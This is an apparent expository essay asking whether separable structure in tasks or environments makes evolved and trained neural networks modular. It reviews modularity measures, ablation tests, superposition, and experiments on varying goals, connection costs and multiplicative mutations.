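# Does separable structure in the environment make trained neural networks modular?

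## Separable tasks, modular networks and how they are measured

Modularity is the degree to which a system consists of parts that work largely independently. For example, a disease of an animal's stomach can leave its lungs working. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) calls a system modular if the elements of each subsystem connect strongly to one another and weakly to elements elsewhere. In living things, these subsystems are nested, with organ systems containing organs, organs containing tissues, and so on down to proteins and amino acids.

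Artificial neural networks have parts too, but nobody assigns most of them a function. An engineer chooses the network's size, layout and task, and an automatic search determines the rest. Many tasks also have parts. For example, a driver has to read the traffic light and judge the distance to the car ahead, and could do either without the other. The question is whether a search that rewards only good performance on such a task produces a network whose parts match those of the task.

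### Networks and the searches that shape them

A neuron, or unit, in an artificial network multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The weights leading into a layer form a table of numbers called a matrix, and training changes these numbers.

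Nearly all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent. This procedure calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error on the training examples, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many times.

Simulated evolution works without slopes. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) used a typical version in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*. They copied a population of 500 candidate networks, randomly changed some of the copies (mutation), scored all 1,000 networks against a goal, and kept 500 using a rule that favours high scores (selection). They then repeated these steps. In both kinds of search, only the score counts, and it doesn't reward tidy wiring unless the experimenter adds a term for it.

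### The hypothesis and where it came from

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set out the hypothesis in a 2019 blog post, *Evolution of Modularity*, based on a chapter of the biologist Uri Alon's systems biology textbook. Wentworth summarized it as "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment."

The post begins with the observation that organisms look modular at many scales. For example, biologists can swap a bacterium's receptor circuits so that it follows a different chemical, or alter particular genes so that a fly grows legs where its antennae should be. Circuits produced by simulated evolution are much messier, even though they too result from mutation and selection, so something else must differ. Following Alon, Wentworth proposes that natural environments keep changing one piece at a time.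 A new habitat may offer different food without altering the air, which favours an animal whose digestion can change while its breathing stays the same. The experimental version of this idea is called modularly varying goals.

Wentworth also gives a contrasting example. The requirements on the ribosome, which builds proteins in every cell, hardly vary, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. These examples fit the hypothesis well, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and Wentworth concedes having seen no quantitative evidence that natural environments vary in this way.

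It was less clear from the start whether networks trained by gradient descent are modular. In a later comment under the post, Wentworth grouped them with organisms, since researchers had reported considerable modularity in them. He also argued more broadly that any system optimised for goals in our world should tend to develop a structure that mirrors the world's, and that people should therefore be able to understand the insides of trained networks, at least if they know the environment in question.

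If separable tasks made networks modular, it would matter a good deal for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that only this kind of study could establish, among other things, that a model lacks some capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. They also report that the analysis scales badly, partly because the computations behind a complex behaviour may be spread over many components. A network whose modules matched the parts of its task would ease this problem, because a researcher could work on one module without keeping the rest in mind. If the hypothesis holds, suitable training data might be enough to produce such networks. Otherwise, engineers have to impose the structure, as some already do by forcing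 most weights or activities to zero, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Four ways for a task to come apart

"Separable" can mean several things, and an experimenter who varies one of them has not necessarily varied the others.

The most visible kind of separable structure is separate inputs, where each sub-task uses its own part of the network's input. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks with two halves and, in one version, gave each half a different handwritten digit. This layout partly separates the sub-tasks before training begins.

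Statistical independence is a property of the data, meaning that the value of one variable carries no information about the value of another. Variables in real data are rarely fully independent. Béna and Goodman give the example of photographs, where horses tend to have green backgrounds and cars tend to have grey ones.

A task can also consist of sub-tasks, depending on how its required outputs relate to its inputs. Friedlander and colleagues call a goal modular if a modular structure can satisfy it. Their biological example is the bacterium *E. coli*, in which lactose affects one set of genes and a DNA-damage signal another, with little crosstalk.

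Finally, the goal can change over time by combining the same sub-goals in different ways. For example, the network might first have to detect whether two patterns are both present, and later whether at least one of them is.

A result about independent variables does not by itself show what happens with separable tasks. Two coin flips are independent, but the task of reporting whether they match can't be split, because neither coin alone supplies any part of the answer. The task of copying out two numbers does split into two, even when the numbers always rise and fall together.

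### A separable goal with a mixed solution

A network trained on two unrelated sub-tasks need not keep them apart, as the copying task shows. In this task, a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no nonlinear function must produce outputs equal to its inputs. If A is the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and B is the matrix of weights out of it, the network succeeds whenever BA is the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged.

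The modular solution makes both matrices diagonal: the first input feeds only the first hidden neuron, which feeds only the first output, and likewise for the second. But this pair also works:

A = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]  and  B = ½ [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

If the inputs are 3 and 1, the first hidden neuron adds them to get 4, and the second subtracts them to get 2. The outputs are half the sum of 4 and 2, which is 3, and half their difference, which is 1. The network copies its inputs exactly, although each hidden neuron mixes both inputs and no weight is zero. Both this network and the diagonal one have zero error, so selecting on error alone does not favor the diagonal one.

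Friedlander and colleagues point out that any invertible A will work, because its inverse can serve as B. A has four free entries, but only two if it must be diagonal, so modular solutions have measure zero and a solution picked at random would be mixed with probability one. A separable goal therefore permits a modular network but does not require one. When a modular network does appear, something besides the goal has favoured it, perhaps the search procedure, a cost on connections, the nonlinear function or the distribution of the data.

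If the hidden neurons use a ReLU and the inputs are positive, the diagonal network still copies the inputs correctly, but the mixed network can fail. Given 1 and 3, its hidden neurons compute 4 and −2, the ReLU sets the −2 to zero, and the outputs are 2 and 2. A designer could fix this by adding a constant to the second hidden neuron, large enough to keep it positive, and subtracting its effect from the outputs. The size of the constant depends on which extreme values of the two inputs occur together. Theorists have since developed this idea under the name "range independence".

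According to Barez and colleagues, a function that acts on each neuron separately makes individual neurons meaningful units of description. Without such a function, individual neurons have no special status. This is the case in the residual stream, the shared channel through which the layers of a transformer (the design behind today's language models) pass information to one another. The natural unit there is a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, or a subspace, which is a set of such directions.

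### Mixed neurons and superposition

Neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input are common in trained networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for brain neurons that respond to several variables at once.

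The copying network shows one way such neurons arise. Its first input produces the hidden pattern (1, 1) and its second produces (1, −1). These two directions are at right angles, so the hidden layer represents both inputs without loss or compression, but they do not line up with the neurons, so each neuron responds to both inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example, two features rotated by 45 degrees, to distinguish this case from superposition.

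Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has neurons, which forces some of the directions representing those features to overlap. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible instance, two features in one neuron. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The neuron's activity is the first feature minus the second, so it is 1 if only the first is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. A nonlinear readout that takes the positive part as the first feature and the negative part as the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². If each feature appears 5% of the time, this readout captures about 95% of the variance of each, whereas the best linear readout captures half, however rare the features are.

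Superposition complicates the hypothesis because features that seldom occur together can share a neuron with little interference. Data made of rare, independent pieces may therefore push a network towards sharing neurons instead of forming separate parts. It is unclear how far large models use superposition. Barez and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis, not an established fact, for language models. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

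### Scoring the wiring

Researchers measure modularity by looking at a network's connections or at what its parts do. Structural modularity concerns only how dense the connections are within groups of units and how sparse they are between groups.

Simply counting the connections that run between groups will not do. Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out that anyone can bring that count to zero by putting every node into one group. What matters is whether fewer connections cross than chance would lead one to expect. The standard measure, which Newman and Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2003), builds this in. The modularity score Q is the share of connections that fall within groups, minus the share expected if connections were placed at random while every node kept its degree, that is, its number of connections.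 Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, write it as a sum over the groups:

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

Here L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside the group, and d is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. Each connection has two ends, so a fraction d/2L of all ends belongs to the group, and the probability that a random connection has both ends in the group is roughly (d/2L)².

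Two triangles joined by one connection form a network with seven connections, three inside each triangle and one between them. The nodes in each triangle have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7 of the network's 14 connection ends. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and Q for the two together is 5/14, or about 0.36. If all six nodes were in a single group, Q would be 1 − 1 = 0.

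We can score the two copying networks the same way if we ignore the sizes and signs of the weights. The diagonal network consists of two unconnected chains and has a Q of 0.5. In the mixed network, every hidden neuron connects to every input and every output, and no grouping scores above zero.

Each grouping of a network has its own Q, and the network's Q is the highest of these. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) gives its range as at least 0 and less than 1. Probably no fast algorithm can always find the best grouping, so in practice software searches for a good one.

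With so many possible groupings to choose from, the best one in a large network will score well by chance, even if the network has no structure. Guimerà and colleagues considered a random network of 200 nodes in which each pair is connected with probability 0.02, giving about 400 connections. An arbitrary division into seven groups puts about 8 connections inside each group, while the best division typically puts about 36 inside each. That is about 252 of the 400 connections, which gives a Q of nearly 0.5. A random network can therefore score well above 0.3, although Newman had suggested in *Fast algorithm for detecting community structure in networks* (2003) that values above about 0.3 appear to indicate significant structure.

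A Q score therefore means little without a random baseline. Researchers usually generate many random networks with the same size and degrees, find the best grouping of each, and check whether the real network scores higher. For example, rewiring the two triangles into a hexagon with one long diagonal leaves every degree unchanged but lowers the best achievable Q from 0.36 to 0.12. So 0.36 is a high score for those six nodes but would be unremarkable for a sparse network of 200.

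Q is also hard to apply to neural networks because it is defined on graphs, and researchers must first convert a network's weights, which have sizes and signs, into connections. Two strong connections can cancel each other's effect, for instance, and still count as strong. Some researchers use a different score, based on how little weight one must cut to divide the graph into pieces, but it has the same conversion problem.

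### Testing what the parts do

Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts of a network carry out different functions. Béna and Goodman take their criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules. By these criteria, a module carries out a sub-function of a larger function, responds only to certain kinds of input, and has limited access to information held elsewhere. Damage to it leaves the other modules working. Specialisation is a narrower term for the degree to which a given part serves one sub-task and not the others.

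A network can score high on structural modularity even when its modules are only weakly specialised. Béna and Goodman built networks from two densely connected halves and set the fraction p of possible connections between the halves that were present. In these networks Q equals (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), so a Q above 0.4 requires p below about one in nine. Even at that level the halves were only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5, where there are almost no connections between the halves.

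The most direct test of what part of a network does is ablation, which means removing or overwriting that part and seeing which abilities suffer. A single ablation is weak evidence. If damaging part A ruins a network's arithmetic but not its spelling, A may be the arithmetic module, or arithmetic may just be the harder task and the first to fail after any damage. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty alone cannot produce. In a double dissociation, ablating A harms arithmetic but not spelling, and ablating another part, B, harms spelling but not arithmetic.

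Neurologists have long reasoned this way from brain injuries, but Béna and Goodman cite work in which conclusions from single lesions, including double dissociations, turned out to be unreliable. Redundancy is one likely cause. If two parts can each do the job, removing only one changes nothing, and the experimenter may conclude that neither was involved.

The result also depends on what counts as a part, as the copying networks show. In the diagonal network, silencing the first hidden neuron destroys only the first output, and silencing the second destroys only the second, which is a clean double dissociation. The mixed network shows a double dissociation when the parts are directions in the hidden activity, but not when they are single neurons. With 3 and 1 as inputs, silencing the first hidden neuron gives outputs of 1 and −1, and silencing the second gives 2 and 2, so both outputs are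 wrong each time. Removing only the direction (1, 1) from the hidden activity gives 0 and 1, which removes the first number and leaves the second intact. Removing only the direction (1, −1) gives 3 and 0, which does the reverse.

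## Simulated evolution with changing goals

Simulated evolution rarely produces modules when its goal stays the same. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains that non-modular solutions greatly outnumber modular ones, as the copying network illustrated, and usually score a little better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because modules can be connected in so many ways that at least one new connection nearly always raises the score.

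Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reversed this in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) by using modularly varying goals, where each new goal combines the same sub-goals in a different way.

### Logic circuits and an eight-pixel retina

Kashtan and Alon first evolved circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs false only when both of its inputs are true, and enough of them together can compute any logical function. One goal was (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR is true if exactly one input is true. The other goal had an OR in place of the AND. The two goals require different answers on 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that computes one of them perfectly gets only half the answers right on the other.

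A typical circuit that evolved under the first goal alone had 10 gates and no separable parts. When the goal switched every 20 generations, evolution produced a circuit of 11 gates in three modules. Two modules each computed an XOR, and the third combined their results. After each switch, a few connections changed and the circuit met the new goal.

They also evolved small neural networks that took input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns of four pixels counted as an object. The network had to detect whether there was an object on the left AND on the right or, after the goal switched, on the left OR on the right. Here too the sub-goals stayed the same, and only the rule for combining them changed.

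*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, a review by Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), reports that both systems became modular under modularly varying goals but not under a fixed goal, where modular starting designs quickly lost their modularity. Goals that changed at random produced no modules, so change alone was not enough.

The changing goals also made evolution faster. Kashtan, Noor and Alon measured this in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007). They defined the speed-up as the median number of generations that a random starting population needed to reach a perfect solution under a fixed goal, divided by the median under varying goals. The speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under the fixed goal, so a goal that took ten times as long as another when fixed took only about twice as long under varying goals. Goals that varied at random seldom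 sped up evolution.

### An exactly solvable model

To find out why this happens, Kashtan and colleagues looked for the simplest system that behaves the same way. Their "organism" is a single matrix A that turns N input numbers into N output numbers. The inputs might stand for the amounts of various nutrients, and the outputs for the activity of the genes that use them.

A goal is a short list of inputs, each with the output it should produce. It is modular if the inputs and outputs fall into groups such that each output depends only on the inputs in its own group. A block-diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere outside some square blocks along its diagonal, can then meet the goal. The fitness of a matrix is

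F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

The columns of V are the inputs, the columns of U are the desired outputs, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The middle term penalises large weights, and the last term penalises wrong outputs. Correct outputs matter much more than small weights, so ε is small.

In an example with two inputs, goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The identity matrix, which is modular, meets both goals.

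Let a and b be the entries in the first row of A. Goal 1 only requires that a + b = 1. Of the solutions, a = b = ½ has the smallest penalty for large weights, because it has the smallest sum of squares. The best matrix for goal 1 therefore has ½ in all four places, with a penalty of ε, whereas the identity matrix has a penalty of 2ε. Under a constant goal, evolution ends up with a completely mixed matrix.

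It also takes a long time to get there. Kashtan and colleagues treat evolution as hill climbing, in which each entry changes in proportion to the slope of the fitness function. (This is gradient descent with the sign reversed, so the same algebra covers a one-matrix network trained on alternating tasks. They got similar results with populations that mutate and compete.) The equations separate if we follow the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b. Under goal 1 they are

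ds/dt = −4(s − 1) − 2εs  and  dd/dt = −2εd

The sum approaches 1 at a rate of 4 + 2ε, while the difference shrinks at a rate of 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the first rate is about 200 times the second. The matrix therefore moves quickly to the line of solutions and then slowly along it towards the midpoint.

Goal 2 requires that a − b = 1, so the difference moves quickly to 1 and the sum drifts slowly, the reverse of what happens under goal 1. When the goals alternate, each one moves its own quantity to 1 and barely changes the other before the next switch. The sum and the difference both end up near 1, so a is near 1 and b is near 0. The same reasoning applies to the second row, and the result is the identity matrix.

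The speed-up follows from the same equations. If the goals switch very rapidly, we can average them, and the sum and the difference then both settle at a rate of 2 + 2ε. There is no longer a slow direction, because the direction in which fitness is nearly flat under one goal is steep under the other. The matrix reaches its final state in a time of order 1 instead of order 1/ε, so the speed-up is largest when evolution under a fixed goal is slowest.

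For larger matrices, Kashtan and colleagues prove that a goal with k independent input-output pairs leaves N − k slow directions, and that enough alternating goals remove all of them. In their example with three inputs, the modular matrix has a penalty of 5ε, compared with about 3.7ε for the best mixed matrix under one of the goals alone. Modularity therefore carries a permanent penalty and persists only because the goals keep changing.

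### What the model leaves out

In this model, alternating goals lead to whatever solution the goals share, and that solution is modular only if the experimenter chose goals that share a modular one. Suppose goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (2, 0) and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (0, 2). A diagonal matrix can meet either goal alone, but the only matrix that meets both is [[1, 1], [1, −1]], which has no zeros. Alternating between these goals leads to this non-modular matrix just as quickly as other goals lead to a modular one. Kashtan and colleagues note that such cases also exist for larger matrices but are rare. Two random goals usually share no solution, and the matrix then circles around a compromise that meets neither goal.

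They also acknowledge that a linear system can satisfy all the goals at once, so presenting them together would work as well as alternating them. The logic circuits can't satisfy both of their goals at once, because the goals require different outputs for half of the inputs. A circuit therefore has to change each time the goal switches, which favors designs that need only a small change. The linear model comes closer to this situation when its two goals have slightly different modular solutions. The matrix then becomes modular and afterward moves back and forth between the two solutions.

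A more serious omission for neural networks is that the model has no hidden layer. The mixed copying network already meets both of the original goals, so alternating them creates no pressure for it to change. The penalty on large weights doesn't favor the diagonal network either, at least when it depends on their squares. If every weight in the two matrices is 1/√2 or −1/√2, with the same pattern of signs as before, the mixed network still copies perfectly, and its squared weights add up to 4, as in the diagonal network. The proof shows why inputs and outputs separate into groups, but it doesn't extend to the neurons between them.

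The model also has no local peaks. Kashtan and colleagues expect that adding them would increase the advantage of changing goals, because populations evolving under a constant goal would get stuck on them. Finally, hill climbing does not represent the form that mutations take, which can matter a good deal. Friedlander and colleagues found that modular goals led to modular structure when mutations multiplied the weights by random numbers, but not when they added random amounts to them.

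### Changing environments and swapped genes

Changing environments can also produce modules when the environments themselves have no modular structure. *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* (Sun and Deem, 2007) models proteins as sequences of 120 amino acids. Each sequence belongs to a structure, a list of 346 pairs of interacting positions. Each pair adds a random number to the protein's energy, depending on which amino acids occupy the two positions, and lower energy means higher fitness. These random numbers represent the environment, and when it changes, each number has some probability, typically 40%, of being redrawn.

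The simulation runs on three time scales. Within one environment, the 1,000 sequences that share a structure mutate, exchange segments and compete for about 20 rounds. The better half survives each round. Then the environment changes. After about 10,000 environments, the 300 structures compete. Those in the top 5%, ranked by how well their sequences have done overall, reproduce, and mutation moves a few of their interactions to other pairs of positions. The number of interactions never changes, so modularity can only come from rearranging them.

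The exchange of segments represents horizontal gene transfer, in which organisms acquire genes from organisms other than their parents. Sun and Deem divided the sequence into 12 blocks of ten positions and let pairs of sequences swap whole blocks. They measured modularity by the number of interactions that fall inside a block, which is 22 in a random structure. The number rose steadily from 22 when the environment changed and sequences could swap blocks, but stayed at 22 if either condition was missing.

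Swapping explains this because a block that works well in one sequence is likely to work in another if its positions interact mainly with each other. If they interact with positions elsewhere, the swap breaks those interactions. Structures with self-contained blocks can therefore use swaps to adapt faster, which helps only when there is something new to adapt to.

This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it may seem. The modules match the segments that sequences exchange. They can't be mirroring the environment, because the random numbers that make it up change independently of one another and don't come in blocks. Modularity still rose when the swapped segments had random lengths and starting points, probably because neighbouring positions still tended to be swapped together. Lorenz and colleagues call Kashtan and Alon's results "templated modularity" because the goals supply the pattern,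 whereas in Sun and Deem's model the pattern comes from the exchange of segments. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts one network and exchanges no segments with others, so it has no obvious counterpart to this second source of modularity.

### Past environments as training data

A lineage that has adapted to a few combinations of sub-goals may not be ready for a new one. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) treat this as the problem of generalisation in machine learning, with past environments as the training data and future environments as the test. An organism that can produce only the forms that selection favoured in the past has overfitted, like a network that has memorised its training examples.

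Kouvaris and colleagues evolved a simulated network of genes that regulate one another. The network develops an initial pattern of gene activity into an adult, which one can picture as an insect with four features, such as front wings and antennae, each either present or absent. Eight combinations of features count as useful adults. Selection favoured only three of these, one at a time, switching to the next after a fixed interval. The researchers then gave the evolved network random starting patterns and recorded which adults it produced.

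With an interval of 40,000 generations, the network learned all three adults. It also produced three new combinations from the class, though less often. It did not produce all eight combinations at any interval. Three examples contain accidental patterns, such as two features that always occur together, and the network had learned these as if they were rules.

Machine learning has standard remedies for this, called regularisation, and Kouvaris and colleagues tried their biological equivalents. In one experiment they added random noise to the target, and in two others they penalised the organism's regulatory connections. Noise helped slightly, as did a penalty on the squares of the connection strengths (L2 regularisation). A penalty on their absolute values (L1 regularisation) worked far better, and the network then produced all eight adults. The pressure from an L2 penalty fades as a connection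 weakens, whereas the pressure from an L1 penalty stays the same until the connection is gone. The accidental links between features were weak, so the L1 penalty eliminated them and left the strong links within each feature.

This is good evidence that changing goals alone may not be enough to separate the sub-goals completely, and that a penalty on connections can complete the separation. The strength of the penalty matters, since the network generalised perfectly at 0.22 but learned nothing at 0.4. Kouvaris and colleagues also expect L1 to have an advantage only where dependencies between the modules are weak or unimportant, as they were by design in this class.

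### How often the goals must change

Switching cannot be too fast in the solvable model, because the average of the two goals still has an exact solution. The goals only have to switch well before the slow drift finishes, which takes a time of about 1/ε. If the two modular solutions differ slightly, each goal must also last long enough for the matrix to move from one solution to the other.

In models whose goals conflict, the goals can also change too quickly. When Kouvaris and colleagues switched targets every two generations, the network settled on a single adult form that combined the most common version of each feature across the three targets and matched none of them. With 4 million generations per target, it learned only the first. In Sun and Deem's model, modularity grew faster the more often the environment changed, up to about one change every five rounds. With more frequent changes,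 the population experiences only the average environment, which is constant, according to He, Sun and Deem (2009), a longer version of *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals*.

The range between these limits is wide, so the rate of change does not need fine tuning, but the changes must continue for modularity to last. In the solvable model, once the goal stops changing, modularity decays along the slow direction that alternating goals had removed. If ε is 0.01, the modular structure takes about half a time unit to form and about fifty time units to fade. Sun and Deem also started some populations with 147 interactions inside the blocks, and that number fell when the environment stayed constant. These models predict that species in stable surroundings should gradually become less modular. Biologists have tested this prediction on bacteria.

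### Whether natural environments change in this way

The argument from changing goals applies to living things only if a fixed set of sub-goals keeps recurring in new combinations in nature. Kashtan suggests in the Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals* that an organism's sub-goals might be to eat, to avoid being eaten and to reproduce, and that every environment requires a different combination of them. This seems reasonable, although these needs are much less separable than the sub-goals in the experiments. An antelope uses the same eyes and legs to find grass and to escape from lions, whereas the two XOR functions in the logic circuits share no inputs.

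Natural environments also differ from place to place, so organisms that migrate can face new goals. Kashtan, Parter and colleagues (2009), in *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, evolved logic circuits in four neighbouring places, each with its own combination of shared sub-goals, and let a tenth of each population migrate every generation. They measured modularity with a normalised version of Q, which is close to 0 for non-modular circuits and usually above 0.3 for modular ones. With migration alone, the circuits averaged only 0.16, about the same as when all four places had the same goal. The average rose to 0.40 when the experimenters wiped out one randomly chosen population every 100 generations and let its neighbours recolonise the empty place. Extinctions had no such effect when the goals were the same everywhere.

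The ancestry of the surviving circuits explains the difference. Without extinctions, newcomers nearly always lost to well-adapted residents, and a surviving line of descent moved to a new place less than once in 10,000 generations, so its goal was effectively constant. With extinctions, it moved about once every 260 generations, usually to a place that had just become empty, and so it faced a changing goal. The effect held over three orders of magnitude in the rate of extinction and was strongest at about one extinction every 20 generations. The resulting circuits needed one more gate than the most compact ones, so modularity again had a disadvantage.

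Kashtan, Parter and colleagues offer the Glanville fritillary butterfly as a natural example. It lives in small, scattered populations on dry meadows in south-western Finland. Local populations often die out, and immigrants replace them. The caterpillars feed mainly on two plant species and suffer from two main kinds of parasitoid (insects whose young develop inside the caterpillars). Both the plants and the parasitoids vary widely between meadows. The butterflies would face modularly varying goals if coping with the plants and coping with the parasitoids were separate sub-goals, but that separation is an assumption.

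The solvable model suggests a way to test this. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues proved that the blocks in the evolved matrix match those in the table of correlations between inputs and required outputs, taken over all the goals. For the butterfly, a biologist would have to find out which traits help it in which meadows. If the traits that help with a given plant depend on which parasitoid is present, the demands of plant and parasitoid do not form separate blocks, however often the butterfly disappears from meadows and recolonizes them.

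## Simulated evolution with fixed goals

Simulated evolution with a fixed goal can fail to produce separate modules even for independent sub-tasks. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks with ten inputs and five outputs, where each output had to give the XOR of its own pair of inputs and so needed no information about the other four pairs. When selection rewarded only correct answers, evolution almost never produced a separate module for each pair.

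Modules can still evolve under a fixed goal if something besides the score favours them. This can be a penalty on connections, a different kind of mutation, or a goal that requires one network to settle into several patterns of activity. The task shapes the resulting modules more under some of these conditions than others.

### A cost on connections

Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and signals need more time to travel along longer ones. Clune and colleagues tested whether these demands make networks modular. They used the eight-pixel retina from Kashtan and Alon's experiments but kept the goal the same throughout. The network had to detect whether there was an object on the left AND on the right.

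Each network had up to 14 hidden neurons in three layers, and its performance was the share of the 256 possible retina patterns that it classified correctly. The researchers ran evolution 50 times with selection for performance alone and 50 times with selection for both performance and a low sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The inputs and the output had fixed positions, and the software placed the hidden neurons where they made this sum smallest. Each run had 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations.

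Clune and colleagues did not subtract the cost from the performance. Instead, one network beat another if it was at least as good in both respects and better in one of them. To keep performance more important, they considered cost only 25% of the time, at random, and otherwise compared performance alone. The cost made a large difference to the networks that evolved:

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
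|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which left and right inputs fell into different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a pair of neurons that solved the two sub-tasks perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Patterns classified correctly (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to adapt from AND to OR (median) | 65 | 3 |
| Generations needed to adapt from OR to AND (median) | 222.5 | 12 |

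To check whether a network had split the retina, the researchers divided the network into the two groups that gave the highest Q and checked whether the left and right inputs fell into different groups. They call this split functional modularity, but it describes the network's wiring. The pairs of neurons are better evidence about function, because one neuron's output showed exactly whether the left side held an object, and the other's did the same for the right. Such pairs appeared in fewer than half of the runs even with a cost, so the cost made a clean separation between left and right much more likely but did not guarantee it.

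Networks performed better when selection also favored having fewer connections. Clune and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution has fewer values to tune in such networks. A mutation in a modular network is also less likely to disrupt the parts that already work.

### Why performance alone does not find the modules

One possible explanation is that modular networks solve the retina task less well. To test this, Clune and colleagues looked for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They sampled more than two billion random networks, but none performed well. They therefore wrote a search algorithm that favoured networks for performing well and for differing in connection cost and modularity from those already found.

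The map contains perfect networks at every level of modularity, so selection for performance does not favor the modular ones, just as zero error did not single out the diagonal copying network. Below a cost of about 125, the perfect networks become more modular as cost falls, and those with the lowest cost are highly modular. Selection for low cost moved populations into this region of the map, which no run with selection for performance alone reached.

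The map also bears on "modularity overhead", the performance that a design gives up by being modular. Lipson's *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems* describes this overhead as familiar in engineering. A product made in one piece can often outperform one made of separate units, because information, energy and materials pass directly between its parts. Modularity helps later, when someone has to adapt the design. The evolved logic circuits that needed one more gate to be modular show this overhead, but modular designs lose no accuracy on the retina task. Clune and colleagues add that overhead matters only when comparing the best possible designs. A search that seldom reaches the best design may do better if something steers it towards modular ones.

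They also measured how quickly the networks adapted to a new goal. They collected 50 perfect networks from each treatment, which took 110 runs with a connection penalty and 320 without, then replaced AND with OR in the task. Networks evolved with the penalty typically needed 3 generations to become perfect again, and the others needed 65. Modularity probably explains much of this difference, since only the rule for combining the two sides had changed. But the penalty stayed in force after the switch, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of starting out modular from the benefit of continued selection under the penalty.

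With a fixed goal, a cost produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective rate. Combining the two produced more modularity than either alone. The cost still produced modular networks when goals changed too slowly to have much effect by themselves.

### How much the task contributes

The most important control for the hypothesis that modules mirror the task used a task with no separable parts. Networks had to detect whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. A connection cost raised Q on this task too, though not as far as on the separable one. Some of the modularity in the main experiment therefore does not depend on the structure of the task, and a high Q in a network evolved under a connection cost is not enough to show that its task was separable.

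The task seems to determine where the modules lie. On the five XOR problems, evolution with a connection cost produced a separate module for each problem in nearly every run. The retina result did not depend on the physical layout of the inputs. When Clune and colleagues shuffled the input positions, so that left and right pixels no longer sat on opposite sides, Q was still 0.35, which did not differ significantly from the main result. A cost on the number of connections, regardless of their length, also produced modular networks.

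Two further controls show that selection has to act on the cost itself. Modularity did not rise when a random number replaced the cost as the second objective. It also did not rise when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, and the networks did not even end up with fewer connections.

Low connection cost need not come with high modularity on other tasks. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes the evolution of reservoirs, recurrent networks in which training changes only the output weights. Selection for accurate forecasts lowered connection cost without any explicit penalty, but modularity stayed within a narrow band, and the lowest achievable cost was about the same at every level of modularity in that band. It is also uncertain how well a connection cost works under gradient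 descent. Béna and Goodman point out that two studies needed an additional regularisation or optimisation technique to obtain modules that way.

### Mutations that multiply

Selection can also favour modules without a penalty on connections if mutations tend to keep weak connections weak. Most simulations mutate a weight by adding a random number to it. Friedlander and colleagues compared this rule with one that multiplies the weight by a random number, usually close to 1.

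The simplest example has two weights, x and y, and a fitness of −(x + y − 1)². Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is equally good, so the best solutions form a line. The population quickly reached this line under both mutation rules. When mutations added random numbers to the weights, the population then spread out along the line. When mutations multiplied the weights by random numbers, it gathered where one weight is close to 0 and the other is close to 1.

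This happens because a multiplying mutation changes a weight in proportion to its size. Suppose a weight x is 0.01 and the random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical addition changes x by about 0.1, ten times its size, while multiplying x by 0.9 or 1.1 changes it by only 0.001. A weight that becomes small therefore tends to stay small, and networks with some weights near zero accumulate in the population.

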